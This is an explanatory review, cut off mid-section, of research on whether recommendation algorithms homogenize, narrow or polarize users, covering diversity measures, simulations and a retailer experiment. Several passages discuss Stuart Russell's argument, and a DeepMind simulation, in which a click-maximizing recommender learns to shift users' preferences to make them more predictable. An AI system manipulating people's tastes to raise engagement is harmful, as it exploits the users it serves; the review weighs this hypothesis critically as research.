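# Do recommendation algorithms homogenize or polarize their users? The empirical evidence

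## The claim that recommenders change their users, and how it is measured

A recommender system, or recommender, is software that picks a few items for each person from a collection too large to browse, such as the videos on YouTube, songs on Spotify, products on Amazon, or posts on Facebook, Instagram or X. Amazon put the first widely known one online in the late 1990s and Netflix followed in 2000, but most social media companies didn't adopt them until the 2010s. Recommenders learn from what people do and also affect what people do next. They might therefore change their users by making them more alike, narrowing what each of them consumes, or setting them against their political opponents.

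### How a recommender works

The big platforms' recommenders share a core design, which the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan describes in *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023). A fast first pass narrows the collection to a few hundred candidates. A model trained on past behaviour then estimates how likely the user is to engage with each one. Engagement means whatever recorded activity the platform is trying to increase, such as clicks, likes, comments or minutes watched. The user sees the candidates roughly in order of that estimate, with some adjustments, for example to keep one author from filling the feed.

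X (2026), the former Twitter, documents the scoring step of its "For You" feed in public. From a user's engagement history the model computes a probability for each of fifteen actions on a post, among them liking it, replying, lingering on it and blocking its author. The post's score is a weighted sum:

score = Σᵢ wᵢ × P(actionᵢ)

Likes and reposts carry positive weights; blocks, mutes and reports carry negative ones. The highest scores get shown.

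The platform then logs what the user does and trains the next version of the model on that log. The new model influences the user's next choices, a cycle that *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) calls a feedback loop. The log doesn't distinguish what users like from what they were shown. If the system put forty cooking videos at the top of someone's screen and they watched all forty, the retrained model will treat those views as evidence that the person loves cooking.

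The metric a recommender optimizes also matters. Until 2012, YouTube ranked videos by how likely users were to click on them, and misleading thumbnails spread across the site. It then switched to ranking by expected watch time.

### Predictable users, filter bubbles and hits

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argued from this set-up in *Human Compatible* (2019) that the solution to maximizing clicks "is to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable," rather than to find out what people like and show it to them. The blogger zachfreitasgroff quoted the passage in order to question it in *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* (2021).

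Russell explained the mechanism on a World Economic Forum podcast, soon after giving the BBC's Reith Lectures in 2021. The algorithm represents a person only as a click history, say the last hundred or thousand interactions. Training produces a policy, which is a rule for choosing the next item given that history, and selects for the highest long-term click rate. Some sequences of items make people easier to predict, and a policy that serves those sequences gets more clicks later. Training will therefore tend to find such a policy, even though no engineer intended it. The book adds the premise that people with extreme views click more predictably, so making users more predictable also pulls them towards the extremes.

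He was more cautious about the evidence than about the mechanism. On the podcast, he said that the platforms hold the data and that outsiders' analyses are suggestive but not conclusive. By his own account, his claim that algorithms have learnt to manipulate people rested on mathematical models.

The argument requires several things to be true together, including that the system gains from later clicks as well as the next one. Carroll, Dragan, Russell and colleagues (2022) argue in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* that training over a long horizon creates this incentive directly. A score like X's adds up probabilities of actions on the current post, so on its face it doesn't reward anything that happens later. Engineers can still introduce longer-run goals when they tune the feed, and another essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute lists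 return visits per day among the things companies tune for.

A recommender also has to be able to move people in the required direction through its choice of content alone, and the gain from doing so has to be big enough to matter. zachfreitasgroff doubted that it would be, because making people more predictable is hard and the benefit would probably be small compared with noise and with the much larger benefit of showing people what they already like. This report calls the part of a recommender's success that comes from fitting users as they are the "tailoring gain", and the part that comes from changing them the "steering gain". zachfreitasgroff also pointed out that a system can win future clicks by introducing someone to a channel they had never heard of, without changing what that person wants.

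The Knight First Amendment Institute primer has a figure that bears on this. On most platforms users engage with fewer than 1% of the posts recommended to them, and even on TikTok the rate is only a little over 5%. Narayanan's explanation is that people are just not very predictable. If recommenders have been making their users predictable for a decade, they have not got far. (One could also read the low rate as a lot of unclaimed profit for any system that found out how.)

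The activist Eli Pariser had raised an earlier and less precise worry. In an interview with The Marginalian (2011), he defined a filter bubble as "the personal universe of information that you live in online", which personalization assembles for each user. His book of that year used the term for several problems. Albert, Leysen and colleagues, in *Are We Studying the Same Filter Bubble?* (2026), identify among them the loss of chance encounters, the amplification of confirmation bias, a kind of self-administered propaganda, and the displacement of news by gossip.

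Pariser feared that users would drift apart into private worlds, but other people feared that everybody would end up with the same hits. A product with many recorded buyers appears in many people's recommendations, gains more buyers, and so appears in more recommendations. The two fears conflict less than they seem to, because the range of products one person encounters is separate from the range across the whole market. Fleder and Hosanagar's *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall* showed that recommenders can push each person to new products while pushing similar people to the same ones.

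### Consumption, preferences and predictability

A recommender might change what people consume, what they want or believe, or how predictable they are. Consumption means the items they click, play or buy. A preference shift is a change in what a user wants, rather than in what the user is shown or happens to choose. Someone who plays more true-crime podcasts because the app's home screen is full of them has changed their consumption, but if they stop when the screen changes back, their preferences probably never moved. Predictability means how well the best possible predictor could guess a user's next choice.

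Much of the disagreement in this literature comes from treating different measures as if they were the same. Albert and colleagues coded 40 empirical studies of filter bubbles and found that researchers looked for the bubble in the recommendations, in users' behaviour, or in users' preferences. A study of recommendations can find a bubble where a study of preferences finds none, and both can be right. Russell's argument is about a fourth quantity, how predictable users are.

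### Measures of variety, overlap and concentration

For the variety of one user's consumption the usual measure is Shannon entropy. If a share s_c of the user's consumption falls on item (or category) c, then

H = −Σ s_c log₂ s_c

in bits. A user who consumes only one thing scores 0, and an even split over two, four or eight things scores 1, 2 or 3 bits. Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, in *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, a study of podcast recommendations on Spotify, use natural logarithms, so their unit is different (1 bit is about 0.69 of theirs). They also count thirteen podcast categories instead of individual shows, and divide a stream equally among all the categories its show carries. One of their examples is a show with four category tags. A person who played that show and nothing else would get the same entropy as a person who divided their time equally among four single-category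 shows on unrelated subjects. Details like this can move a result.

The Jaccard index measures the overlap between two users as the number of items both have consumed divided by the number that at least one of them has consumed. It ranges from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical sets). Its average over all pairs of users is a measure of homogenization, in which different users come to consume more of the same items. The index doesn't account for how often each user consumes an item, so two people who listen only to A and B have an overlap of 1 even if one plays A all day and the other rarely plays it.

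Holtz and colleagues use a different measure of how far users are from each other, which they call intragroup diversity. For each user, they take one minus the cosine of the angle between the user's vector of category shares and the average vector, and square the result. They then average over users. A higher value means the users are more dissimilar.

Concentration is about totals. If item i has total consumption xᵢ, there are n items and the average is x̄, the Gini coefficient is

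G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄)

The Gini coefficient is 0 when all items are equally popular and approaches 1 when one item out of many accounts for all consumption. Its value depends on which items are counted. For the whole market, Barlacchi and colleagues count every item in the catalogue, including those nobody consumed, but for individual variety they count only the items that the user consumed. Someone who consumed a single item and someone who consumed twenty items equally both score 0 on the individual version, because it measures how evenly people spread their consumption across their items and not how many items they consumed.

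### Four users, four items

Holtz and colleagues illustrate how these measures relate with an example. Four users each consume a different item, A, B, C or D. With a recommender, all four split their consumption equally between A and B. Each user's consumption is then more varied than before, but also identical to that of the other three.

In the opposite case, four users each start out consuming equal amounts of A, B, C and D. Afterwards the first consumes only A, the second only B, and so on, with each user's total consumption unchanged. Every user has narrowed as far as possible, but total sales of each item are the same as before.

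| Measure | All move to (A, B) | Each retreats to one item |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of each user | 0 → 1 bit | 2 → 0 bits |
| Average Jaccard overlap | 0 → 1 | 1 → 0 |
| Gini coefficient of totals | 0 → 0.5 | 0 → 0 |
| Intragroup diversity | 0.25 → 0 | 0 → 0.25 |
| Smallest error, predictor that knows each user | 0 → 0.5 | 0.75 → 0 |
| Smallest error, predictor that knows only the totals | 0.75 → 0.5 | 0.75 → 0.75 |

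The Gini coefficient of 0.5 in the third row comes from totals of 4, 4, 0 and 0. Leaving out the two zeros would bring it back to 0, even though users had abandoned half the catalogue.

Homogenization and individual narrowing can therefore move in opposite directions, as they do in both of these cases. A headline that recommenders "reduce diversity" could refer to either.

The last two rows of the table are relevant to Russell's claim. *On the Accuracy Limits of Sequential Recommender Systems* (Xu, Ding and Li, 2026) defines predictability as the best accuracy that any algorithm could reach on the given data. For a user with history h, this is max P(x | h), the probability of the most likely next item, because no strategy beats always predicting that item. When all four users moved to A and B, the accuracy of a predictor that could tell them apart fell from 100% to 50%. Accuracy rose only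 for a predictor that could not tell them apart, which roughly amounts to ranking items by popularity.

If each user's choices are independent draws from a fixed personal mix, the lowest error rate possible for a system that knows the mix is one minus the share of the user's favourite item. Other people's choices don't affect this minimum, which falls only if the user's own choices narrow toward the favourite. A finding that recommenders make people more alike therefore does not by itself support the claim that they make people more predictable to a personalized system, and may even count against it.

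Entropy and predictability are related but different. Xu and colleagues prove that if the next choice has H bits of entropy given the history, the best achievable accuracy is at least 2 to the power −H. No item is more probable than the likeliest one, so the surprise −log₂ P(x) of every item is at least that of the likeliest, and so is the average surprise, which is H. One bit of entropy therefore guarantees an accuracy of at least a half, and two bits at least a quarter. The bound is exact when the possible choices are equally likely, but it can be far too low when they aren't. For example, a listener who plays song A half the time and otherwise picks at random from 1,024 other songs has an entropy of 6 bits. That guarantees an accuracy of only 1 in 64, but always guessing A would be right half the time.

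Predictability given the history also depends on the order of a user's choices. Someone who strictly alternates between A and B has one full bit of entropy when it is calculated from the share of each, but anyone who saw the last play can predict the next one perfectly. The entropy that experimenters usually report is calculated from shares and ignores order, so it is only a rough guide to how predictable people have become. Predictability also doesn't guarantee revenue, because a user who never clicks on anything is perfectly predictable. Russell's argument requires the narrower condition that the system can reliably find something a user will click on.

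### Issue polarization and affective polarization

Measuring political effects requires survey questions, because a click on an article reveals little about whether the reader agreed with it. Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues (2024), in *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours*, note at least twelve definitions of polarization in use. Two of these definitions cover most experiments on feeds.

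Issue polarization means that opinions on policy move further apart or towards the extremes. Researchers ask people where they stand on issues such as immigration or taxes, put the answers on a common left-right scale, and measure the gap between each party's average supporters or how far individuals are from the middle. If everyone moves two points to the right, the gap between the parties stays the same even though opinions have changed.

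Affective polarization concerns people's feelings toward political parties, and researchers usually measure it with a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate each party or its supporters from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). The measure is the rating of one's own side minus the rating of the other, so a person who gives 80 and 20 has a gap of 60. The gap can shrink because people warm to their opponents or because they cool toward their own party, so a careful study reports the two ratings separately. People can also come to detest the other party without changing their policy views, so an experiment that measures polarization only in feelings or only in policy views can't show whether the other changed.

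To compare results across scales, researchers often divide an effect by the standard deviation (SD) of the outcome, which measures how much people's scores vary. If thermometer gaps have an SD of 30 degrees, an intervention that lowers the average gap by 3 degrees has an effect of 0.1 SD.

### What simulations, audits and experiments can establish

In a simulation, researchers program the users' behavior as well as the recommender. In the model of Barlacchi and colleagues, a simulated shopper picks from a list of twenty recommendations with some fixed probability, and otherwise chooses from a personal set made up of 40% generally popular items, 40% items from the shopper's own past and 20% random unfamiliar ones. The recommender is retrained every simulated month for two years. Researchers can switch it off for the whole period, which no company would do, or repeat the run with a different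 algorithm and everything else unchanged. However, the 40-40-20 mix and the rule by which shoppers choose from it are assumptions. A simulation can therefore show that a mechanism is sufficient to produce homogenization, but not whether that mechanism is at work on a real platform such as Amazon.

Even in a simulation, the choice of comparison can reverse the result. Barlacchi and colleagues found that heavier use of recommendations mostly went with more individual variety when they compared simulated worlds at the end of the two years. Within each world, individual variety fell over time, but it did so at every level of use, so the decline is hard to attribute to the recommendations.

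In an audit, researchers study a real platform from outside by recording what it recommends, either to scripted accounts that watch or click according to a plan or to volunteers who share what they see. This is the most direct way to find out what a platform recommends to whom. Scripted accounts have no opinions and do not lose interest or leave, so they can show that a path towards extreme videos exists, but not that people take it. Volunteers' recommendations reflect their own earlier choices as well as the algorithm, and the two influences are hard to separate afterwards.

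Randomized experiments are the best way to test whether recommenders change their users. Users who follow recommendations closely may have been different from the start, and random assignment removes that problem. Holtz and colleagues analyzed data on 852,937 Spotify users who were randomly assigned to get either podcast suggestions based on their music listening or the most popular podcasts in their demographic group. The personalized suggestions narrowed what each user listened to and made users' listening less alike. With so many users, these effects are very unlikely to be due to chance differences between the groups.

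An experiment still measures only the difference between the conditions it compares. The Spotify trial compared two kinds of recommendation, so it cannot show what people would play without recommendations. It ran for two weeks, and Spotify computed both sets of suggestions beforehand and did not update them, so the trial excluded the feedback loop that simulations are designed to study. Most randomized trials are also short, and all of them could miss a slow change in tastes.

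Pappalardo and colleagues, in their review of 144 articles, stress another difficulty with experiments on social networks. Users in the control group read, answer and copy users in the treatment group, so they are never fully untreated. If an algorithm changes what politicians and journalists post, it changes everyone's feed, including those of people assigned not to use it, and comparing the two groups misses that part of the effect. The most informative experiments also need the platform's cooperation. Companies test their recommenders on users all the time, but outside researchers rarely see the results.

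## Simulations that find homogenization, and what happened when one was replicated

Many researchers have studied the feedback loop on simulated customers because they can't run two-year experiments on Amazon's real ones. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulates how repeated rounds of the loop affect what users consume. Later researchers have borrowed from the simulation, disputed it and, in one case, rebuilt it from scratch.

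### A hundred users and six recommenders

Every simulated user u gets some utility from every item i, meaning an amount of enjoyment between 0 and 1. It has two parts:

V_ui = P_ui + Q_ui

The user can foresee P but discovers Q only by consuming the item, and the platform observes neither. Each user's tastes and each item's attributes are lists of 20 numbers, and utility is higher the better the two lists match. Some tastes are much more common than others, so each simulated community has a mainstream and some minorities.

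At every step each user consumes exactly one item that they haven't had before. They pick the item with the highest value of

n^(−0.8) × P_ui

where n is the item's position in the list that the recommender gives them. The first position has a weight of 1, the second 0.57 and the tenth 0.16. An item in tenth place therefore has to look more than six times as attractive as the top item to win. Ten new items arrive at each step and land at random places in people's lists, which stands in for whatever users come across without the recommender's help.

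Chaney and colleagues compared six ways of ordering the list. A popularity recommender puts the most consumed items first for everyone. Content filtering matches an item's attributes with a profile built from the user's past choices. Matrix factorization estimates a few hidden dimensions of taste that would explain who consumed what. Social filtering uses the choices of a user's friends. The other two are benchmarks, one a random order and the other an "ideal" order based on each user's true utilities, which no real platform could produce.

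Each community had 100 users, and the results are averages over ten communities. In one version, users chose among random new items for 50 steps, the recommender trained once on those choices, and 50 more steps followed. In the other, the recommender started after ten steps and retrained at each of the remaining 90, so only in this version did recommendations repeatedly feed back into training.

### Overlap beyond the ideal

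People with similar tastes ought to end up with similar items, so some overlap is a sign that a recommender works. Chaney and colleagues wanted to measure the excess. For each user u they found the user v whose profile, as the algorithm currently estimated it, was most like u's. They took the pair's Jaccard overlap and subtracted the overlap that the same two people would have had under ideal recommendations:

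H(t) = average over all u of [ J_algorithm(u, v, t) − J_ideal(u, v, t) ]

A positive H means that users have become more alike than their tastes warrant.

When the algorithms trained only once, overlap rose slightly above the ideal and then fell back to it. When they retrained at every step, all but the random one raised overlap above the ideal, and the excess kept growing without a matching gain in utility. Users who got less utility than ideal recommendations would have given them tended to overlap more with their nearest neighbour, which fits the idea that people with unusual tastes were getting recommendations suited to other people.

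Two features of the set-up probably contribute to these results. First, a recommender that trains only once can offer only items from the first 50 steps, and users never consume an item twice. They gradually exhaust the best older items and turn to new ones scattered at random through their lists, so the overlap might fade even if feedback had no effect. Second, users can foresee, on average, 98% of the utility of any item. A recommender can therefore give them almost no new information and influences them mostly by changing the order of items in a list, so unsurprisingly it failed to make them happier.

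The recommender changes what users consume in the simulation, but their tastes stay fixed throughout. If Chaney and colleagues had switched it off at step 100, every user would have gone back to choosing by the same 20 numbers they started with. The simulation therefore can't support Stuart Russell's claim that recommenders alter what people want. It also doesn't measure whether anyone became easier to predict.

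### One line of code

In *T-RECS*, Lucherini, Winecoff and colleagues (2021) presented an open-source toolkit for building simulations of this kind and tested it by replicating the Chaney study. They worked from the published description, deliberately not asking for the original code, and ran 400 trials of each algorithm instead of ten. They reproduced the main result, that overlap rose much further above the ideal with repeated training than with a single round.

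The first attempt at replication did not reproduce the result. In *Simulation as Experiment* (Winecoff, Sun and colleagues, 2021), members of the same Princeton team recount that the work took months, even though the original paper was highly detailed. Early on, they had paired each user with the person whose true preferences were most similar, because those pairs would stay the same throughout the run and for every algorithm. Chaney and colleagues had paired users by the algorithm's own estimates, which change whenever it retrains, a difference of one line of code in several hundred.

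When users were paired by their true preferences, matrix factorization and content filtering made them *less* alike than ideal recommendations did. By this measure, ideal recommendations also produced far more overlap than random ones, whereas the two produced about the same amount by the original measure.

Winecoff and colleagues regard both definitions as reasonable. A small example suggests why the two definitions give such different results. Suppose Ann and Bob love jazz, while Carla and Dev love metal. Ideal recommendations give Ann and Bob one set of records and Carla and Dev another. Now suppose an algorithm gets their tastes wrong and gives one set to Ann and Carla and another to Bob and Dev.

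| Pairs compared | Overlap under the algorithm | Overlap under ideal recommendations | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the algorithm's estimates (Ann–Carla, Bob–Dev) | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| By true tastes (Ann–Bob, Carla–Dev) | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| All six possible pairs | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |

The algorithm has put the four listeners in the wrong groups, but they are no more alike overall than they would have been with perfect recommendations. Pairing people by the algorithm's estimates selects those it treats alike, so the measure tends to overstate overlap. Pairing them by their true tastes tends to understate it, because that selects people whom the ideal recommender treats alike.

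Chaney and colleagues also compared random pairs of users, which avoids both problems. Every algorithm except the random one again produced more overlap than the ideal. Of these, the popularity recommender had the largest effect, content filtering had the smallest, and matrix factorization and social filtering were about equal. This result doesn't depend on the disputed line of code, so within the model there is decent support for the claim that the whole population becomes more alike. There is much weaker support for the claim that each user converges on their closest neighbours.

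### Users who narrow by themselves

In Chaney's simulation, users have stable tastes and the recommender makes their behavior more alike. Other researchers have attributed narrowing to the users themselves.

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, a study from DeepMind, let interests change with every recommendation. A user has an interest μ in each item, which can be positive or negative, and clicks on it with probability

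p = 1 / (1 + e^(−μ))

Each time the item appears, the user's interest μ rises by a small amount δ if they click and falls by δ if they don't. The average change is δ(2p − 1), where p is the probability of a click. At μ = 0, the user clicks half the time, so μ doesn't change on average. At μ = 1, they click 73% of the time, so μ rises by 0.46δ on average, which makes the next click more likely. Below zero, they click less than half the time, so μ tends to fall, which makes the next click less likely. Mild likes and dislikes therefore tend to become extreme.

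Jiang and colleagues prove that interests of this kind move without limit as long as the item keeps appearing for any reason, including random recommendation. On this account, the recommender affects only how fast interests change. In their simulation, a user saw five items at a time from a pool of 100, for 5,000 steps. Random recommendations changed the user's interests slowest. Algorithms that explore, by reserving some recommendations for unfamiliar items, changed them faster, and a recommender that always served the items of greatest current interest changed them fastest. Under every method except the random one, the user's interests and the recommendations soon narrowed to the same five items. A steady supply of new items slowed this process, and stopped it for the algorithms that explore.

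A recommender that had access to each item's δ was the quickest of all, because it could serve the items that reinforced themselves most strongly. It also collected the most clicks in the long run. This result illustrates Russell's argument, but it follows from a rule that Jiang and colleagues assumed for their simulated users. In a variant where interests tend back towards a resting level, they stay bounded no matter what the recommender does. That variant is at least as plausible, since people can tire of a favourite song by playing it too often. Jiang and colleagues also note that interests can't be observed directly, so testing the rule on real people would require a good proxy for interests.

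A recommender that "only sets the pace" can also matter in practice, because the theorems describe what happens after infinitely many recommendations, and users receive a finite number. If a recommender brings about in a year a change that would otherwise take a century, it has, for practical purposes, caused that change.

Aridor, Gonçalves and Sikdar (2019), in *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble*, offer a gentler explanation, in which tastes stay fixed but people don't know how much they will like something until they try it. They were trying to explain an earlier finding about film viewers, whose choices narrowed over time even when they weren't following recommendations. User i's value for item n is

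x_in = v_in + βv_n

where v_n is the item's general appeal, v_in is the user's personal deviation from it, and β sets how much general appeal matters. Similar items have similar values, so trying one teaches the user about its neighbours.

In the paper's worked example, a user faces four items arranged in a circle and expects a value of 0 from each. She tries one and finds it is worth 0.5. With the correlation between neighbours set at 0.5, she now expects 0.25 from the two adjacent items and 0.125 from the opposite one, so she chooses an adjacent item next. If the first item had been worth −0.5, she would expect −0.25 from the adjacent items and −0.125 from the opposite one, which would then have the higher expected value. But she is also less uncertain about the adjacent items, so if she dislikes risk enough, she will still choose one of them.

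In the full simulation, each user made 20 choices from 200 items. Without recommendations, users' choices became more and more local. A recommender that revealed each item's general appeal led them to other regions, which made each person's consumption more varied. But because everyone received the same information, they were led to the same regions, which increased homogenization. Jaccard overlap between users was highest with the recommender and lowest without it.

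Among users who were indifferent to risk and had no recommender, those with the most varied consumption tended to be worse off, because they kept trying different items after a run of ones they disliked.

This model idealizes the recommender, which has perfect information about general appeal from the start and never has to learn from a log that its own suggestions have distorted. *Filter Bubble or Homogenization?* (Anwar, Schoenebeck and Dhillon, 2024) simulates recommenders that do have to learn this way. Its 1,000 users value an item by its quality minus the distance between its genre and their favourite genre, and they have only a rough impression of either. Recommenders that relied on past consumption made users much more alike but on average barely changed how varied each person's consumption was. Two opposite effects offset each other in that average, because everyone shifted towards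 the popular middle, which narrowed what people with mainstream tastes consumed and widened what people with niche tastes consumed.

Anwar and colleagues also tried giving users perfect information, which made each person's consumption narrower than it was with no recommender. Aridor found the opposite. Both results make sense given the mistakes that the simulated users make on their own. Aridor's users stick to what they know because they lack information about other items, so perfect information broadens their consumption. In Anwar's simulation, users stray from their favourite genre because they misjudge items, and accurate information leads them back to it. Whether a recommender narrows or widens someone's consumption may depend on which mistake is more common among real people, which can't be determined by simulation.

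| Simulation | What changes in the user | What the recommender works from | Variety of each user | Similarity between users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chaney and colleagues | Only consumption | Logged choices | Not measured | Above the ideal |
| Jiang and colleagues | Interests | Clicks, or the true interests | Falls, even with random recommendations | One user only |
| Aridor and colleagues | Beliefs about items | True general appeal | Higher than without a recommender | Higher than without a recommender |
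| Anwar and colleagues | Only consumption | Logged choices | About the same as without a recommender | Higher than without a recommender |

All three simulations with more than one user find that recommendations make people more alike. Because the simulations make quite different assumptions, their agreement is some evidence for the effect. There is no agreement on whether recommendations narrow what each individual consumes. Winecoff and colleagues warn against reading too much into either pattern, because such simulations differ in their measures, items, users and recommenders all at once, making it impossible to tell which difference causes a disagreement.

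### The loop on Amazon and Last.fm data

The 2026 simulation by Barlacchi and colleagues starts from the records of 1,021 Amazon customers and 366 users of the music service Last.fm. Each simulated person makes as many choices on a given day as their real counterpart did. The researchers ran eight algorithms, with lists of twenty recommendations and monthly retraining, and varied the adoption rate, η, which is the probability that a choice comes from the recommended list.

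Individual variety at the end of the run mostly rose with adoption, strongly on Last.fm and mildly on Amazon, where some algorithms slightly reduced it at intermediate rates. A likely reason for the rise is that people who ignore the recommendations choose from a personal set of candidates made up largely of things they already consume often, so they keep returning to old favourites. A list of twenty recommendations spreads their choices more evenly.

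Users can spread their consumption more evenly without trying more new things. Under an algorithm called SpectralCF, Last.fm users discovered hardly anything new as adoption rose. They divided their listening more equally among what they already played, which counts as greater variety under the individual Gini coefficient.

The fall in individual variety over time, which occurred even at an adoption rate of zero, probably has other causes. People who choose for themselves create a small feedback loop, because whatever they consumed last month is more likely to be among this month's candidates. Some of the decline may also be arithmetic, because the Gini coefficient is calculated from a person's consumption history, which gets longer over time. For example, a shopper might buy coffee half the time and otherwise pick evenly among ten other products. After two purchases, she has probably bought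 two different things once each, for a coefficient of 0. After 200 purchases, she will have bought coffee about 100 times and each of the other products about ten times, for a coefficient of about 0.41, even though her habits haven't changed.

The researchers have changed their interpretation of this result. In *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025) concluded from an earlier simulation on Amazon data that the feedback loop increases individual diversity. Four months later they called such increases illusory because diversity falls over time. The first interpretation seems more accurate for their model, since the way to measure a recommender's effect is to compare the same month with and without it, and on that comparison most of the algorithms increased diversity.

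The effect on similarity between users depended heavily on the algorithm and the data. On Amazon, average Jaccard overlap more than doubled between no adoption and full adoption for three of the eight algorithms: SpectralCF, BPR and DCN-V2. On Last.fm, the largest increase was about 15%, and one algorithm, ItemKNN, slightly reduced overlap.

Barlacchi and colleagues attribute the gap to the sparser data on Last.fm, which after filtering cover 9,254 artists for 366 people. The filtered Amazon data cover only 1,448 items for 1,021 people, so two customers are much more likely to have an item in common. The Amazon "items" also seem to be product categories such as coffee and not individual products, as they were in the 2025 study, so two customers who buy rival brands count as having bought the same thing.

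The small share of the catalogue that some algorithms recommend may also be part of the explanation. According to a table in the paper's appendix, before the simulation began, SpectralCF recommended only about 2% of the Amazon catalogue to anyone, DCN-V2 about 4% and BPR about 7%, while the other five algorithms each recommended between 39% and 71%. SpectralCF's 2% was some 25 items for more than a thousand customers, and people who buy only from so few items can hardly avoid becoming alike. DCN-V2, which caused the largest increase on Last.fm, also recommended only about 7% of the catalogue there, but that was more than 600 of 9,254 artists.

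The same three algorithms concentrated Amazon sales the most. Under SpectralCF, the Gini coefficient of total purchases rose from 0.71 without recommendations to 0.95 with full adoption. In one example, raising the adoption rate from 0.2 to 0.8 increased coffee purchases by 36% and reduced electrical outlet purchases by 86%.

These rankings depend on more than the algorithms themselves. In the 2025 study, SpectralCF and BPR made Amazon customers only moderately more alike. LightGCN had the strongest effect, raising overlap by 110%, while NeuMF lowered it by up to 33%. The two studies used the same collection of purchase histories, but they kept different customers and retrained the algorithms on different stretches of past purchases. Choices like these were apparently enough to move SpectralCF from the middle of the ranking in the 2025 study to the top in the other.

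### From a simulated platform to a real one

Winecoff and colleagues distinguish simulations that give evidence about a particular real system from simulations that show what can happen. In the 1950s the US Army Corps of Engineers built a working hydraulic model of San Francisco Bay and calibrated its pumps with measurements from the real bay. The model indicated that a proposed dam would not improve the city's water supply and would do serious ecological damage. Because the model was calibrated, this was evidence about the actual dam. The economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation resembled no actual city, but it demonstrated that a single preference among individual residents can be enough to divide a whole neighbourhood.

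Most of the recommender simulations are similar in kind to Schelling's. The closest to his in simplicity is Holzleitner, Leitner and Jannach's 2026 study, *On the Sustainability of Fairness and Bias Interventions in Recommender Systems*. Each simulated user picks at random, rather than by taste, from a personal list of 30 recommendations. The algorithm then retrains on the result, and the cycle repeats 50 times. Across four datasets of films, music and shopping, consumption became more concentrated under nearly every algorithm. Retraining on choices from its own recommendations is therefore enough to make an algorithm favour already popular items, even when users choose at random. Holzleitner, Leitner and Jannach caution that the effect may be stronger or weaker in practice, and their simulated users consume only what the recommender suggests.

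Making such a model more realistic would require measuring how people choose and how often they follow recommendations. For the second, Aridor and colleagues cite a 2013 estimate that recommendations accounted for 35% of page views on Amazon and 75% of films watched on Netflix. These figures probably overstate the adoption rate as Barlacchi defines it, because people would have found some of those products and films anyway. In the simulation, overlap on Amazon doubles at an adoption rate of 100%, but most of the increase comes at high rates, so the simulation implies a much smaller effect at 35%.

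The rule for how users choose items is harder to determine. Barlacchi and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that their simulated shoppers ignore price, have no brand loyalty and don't seek novelty, and they called for checks against long-run data from real customers. Chaney and colleagues showed that their results held under other ways of weighting list positions, but this is little evidence that the results are robust to changes in other assumptions, as the pairing of users showed.

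Apart from Jiang's user, who may decline to click, the users in these simulations consume a fixed amount regardless of how good the recommendations are. They take one item per step, or as many as a real customer bought that day. This assumption matters especially for Russell's argument, because a model like that can show users converging but not whether their convergence increased engagement with the platform. It therefore leaves the size of the steering gain open.

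## Randomized experiments at an online retailer and on Spotify

The claim that recommenders make people alike needs to be tested on real customers as well as simulated ones. Fleder and Hosanagar predicted in 2009 that collaborative filters, the algorithms behind "customers who bought this also bought", can widen each person's purchases while concentrating total sales on fewer products. These filters use only records of who has viewed or bought each product, so they can't recommend a product with almost no history, and they recommend popular products often. If a customer looking at a tent buys a recommended lantern that she would never have searched for, her purchases become more varied, but everyone else who looks at the tent is shown the same lantern.

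### A retailer with and without recommendations

Hosanagar later tested the prediction with Dokyun Lee. *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?* (Lee and Hosanagar 2017; journal version 2019) analyzed a two-week experiment in August 2013 on the Canadian website of one of North America's five largest retailers. The experiment covered 1,138,238 users and 82,290 products. The retailer showed 876,301 users no recommendations. Another 124,770 saw a panel of products that people who viewed the current item had also viewed, and 137,167 saw a panel of products that buyers of that item had also bought. The panel usually held six products, and the user's own history influenced which ones appeared.

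The algorithm retrained every three days on data from the whole site, so the trial contained a feedback loop. The loop was weak because more than three-quarters of the people producing that data during the trial never saw a panel.

Both panels concentrated views and purchases. The best-selling subcategory took 2.2% of purchases in the control group and 5.6% with the purchase-based panel. The share of the top five subcategories rose from 10.0% to 14.5%. The effect varied a lot between the store's sixteen departments. The purchase-based panel raised the Gini coefficient of purchases from 0.68 to 0.80 in home and pets but did not change it in apparel. The coefficient rose by a statistically significant amount in seven departments with the purchase-based panel and in four with the view-based one, and it fell significantly in none. When Lee and Hosanagar counted individual products instead of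 subcategories, the coefficient rose in all sixteen departments with either panel.

The control group was more than six times the size of either treatment group, which could have distorted the comparison. A Gini coefficient tends to rise when a sample shrinks, because fewer purchases leave more products with none. Lee and Hosanagar allowed for this by repeatedly drawing smaller samples from the control group, and they got similar results when they made the groups equal in size from the start.

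Purchase-based recommendations seemed to concentrate sales more than view-based ones, but the evidence for a difference is weak. In a direct comparison of purchases by subcategory, only one department of sixteen (office and stationery) passed the usual 5% test, which is about as many as we would expect by chance. The two panels differed more clearly in how they affected viewing and buying. The view-based panel raised the number of items people viewed by 11% and had little effect on how many items each buyer bought. The purchase-based panel did the reverse, raising purchases per buyer by 5%, from 2.44 to 2.56. One possible reason is that people view substitutes together, such as two kettles, but buy complements together, such as a kettle and a teapot.

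Total purchases grew enough that even the least popular subcategories sold more with recommendations than without them. Popular subcategories gained more, so niche products lost market share. A small producer might still welcome the panel, despite the higher Gini coefficient.

### Wider baskets, or a measure with no room to move

Recommendations left individual variety flat or slightly higher across the whole store, even though aggregate variety fell. The effect varied by department. Both panels widened the range of groceries people bought, for example, while the purchase-based panel narrowed the range of toys.

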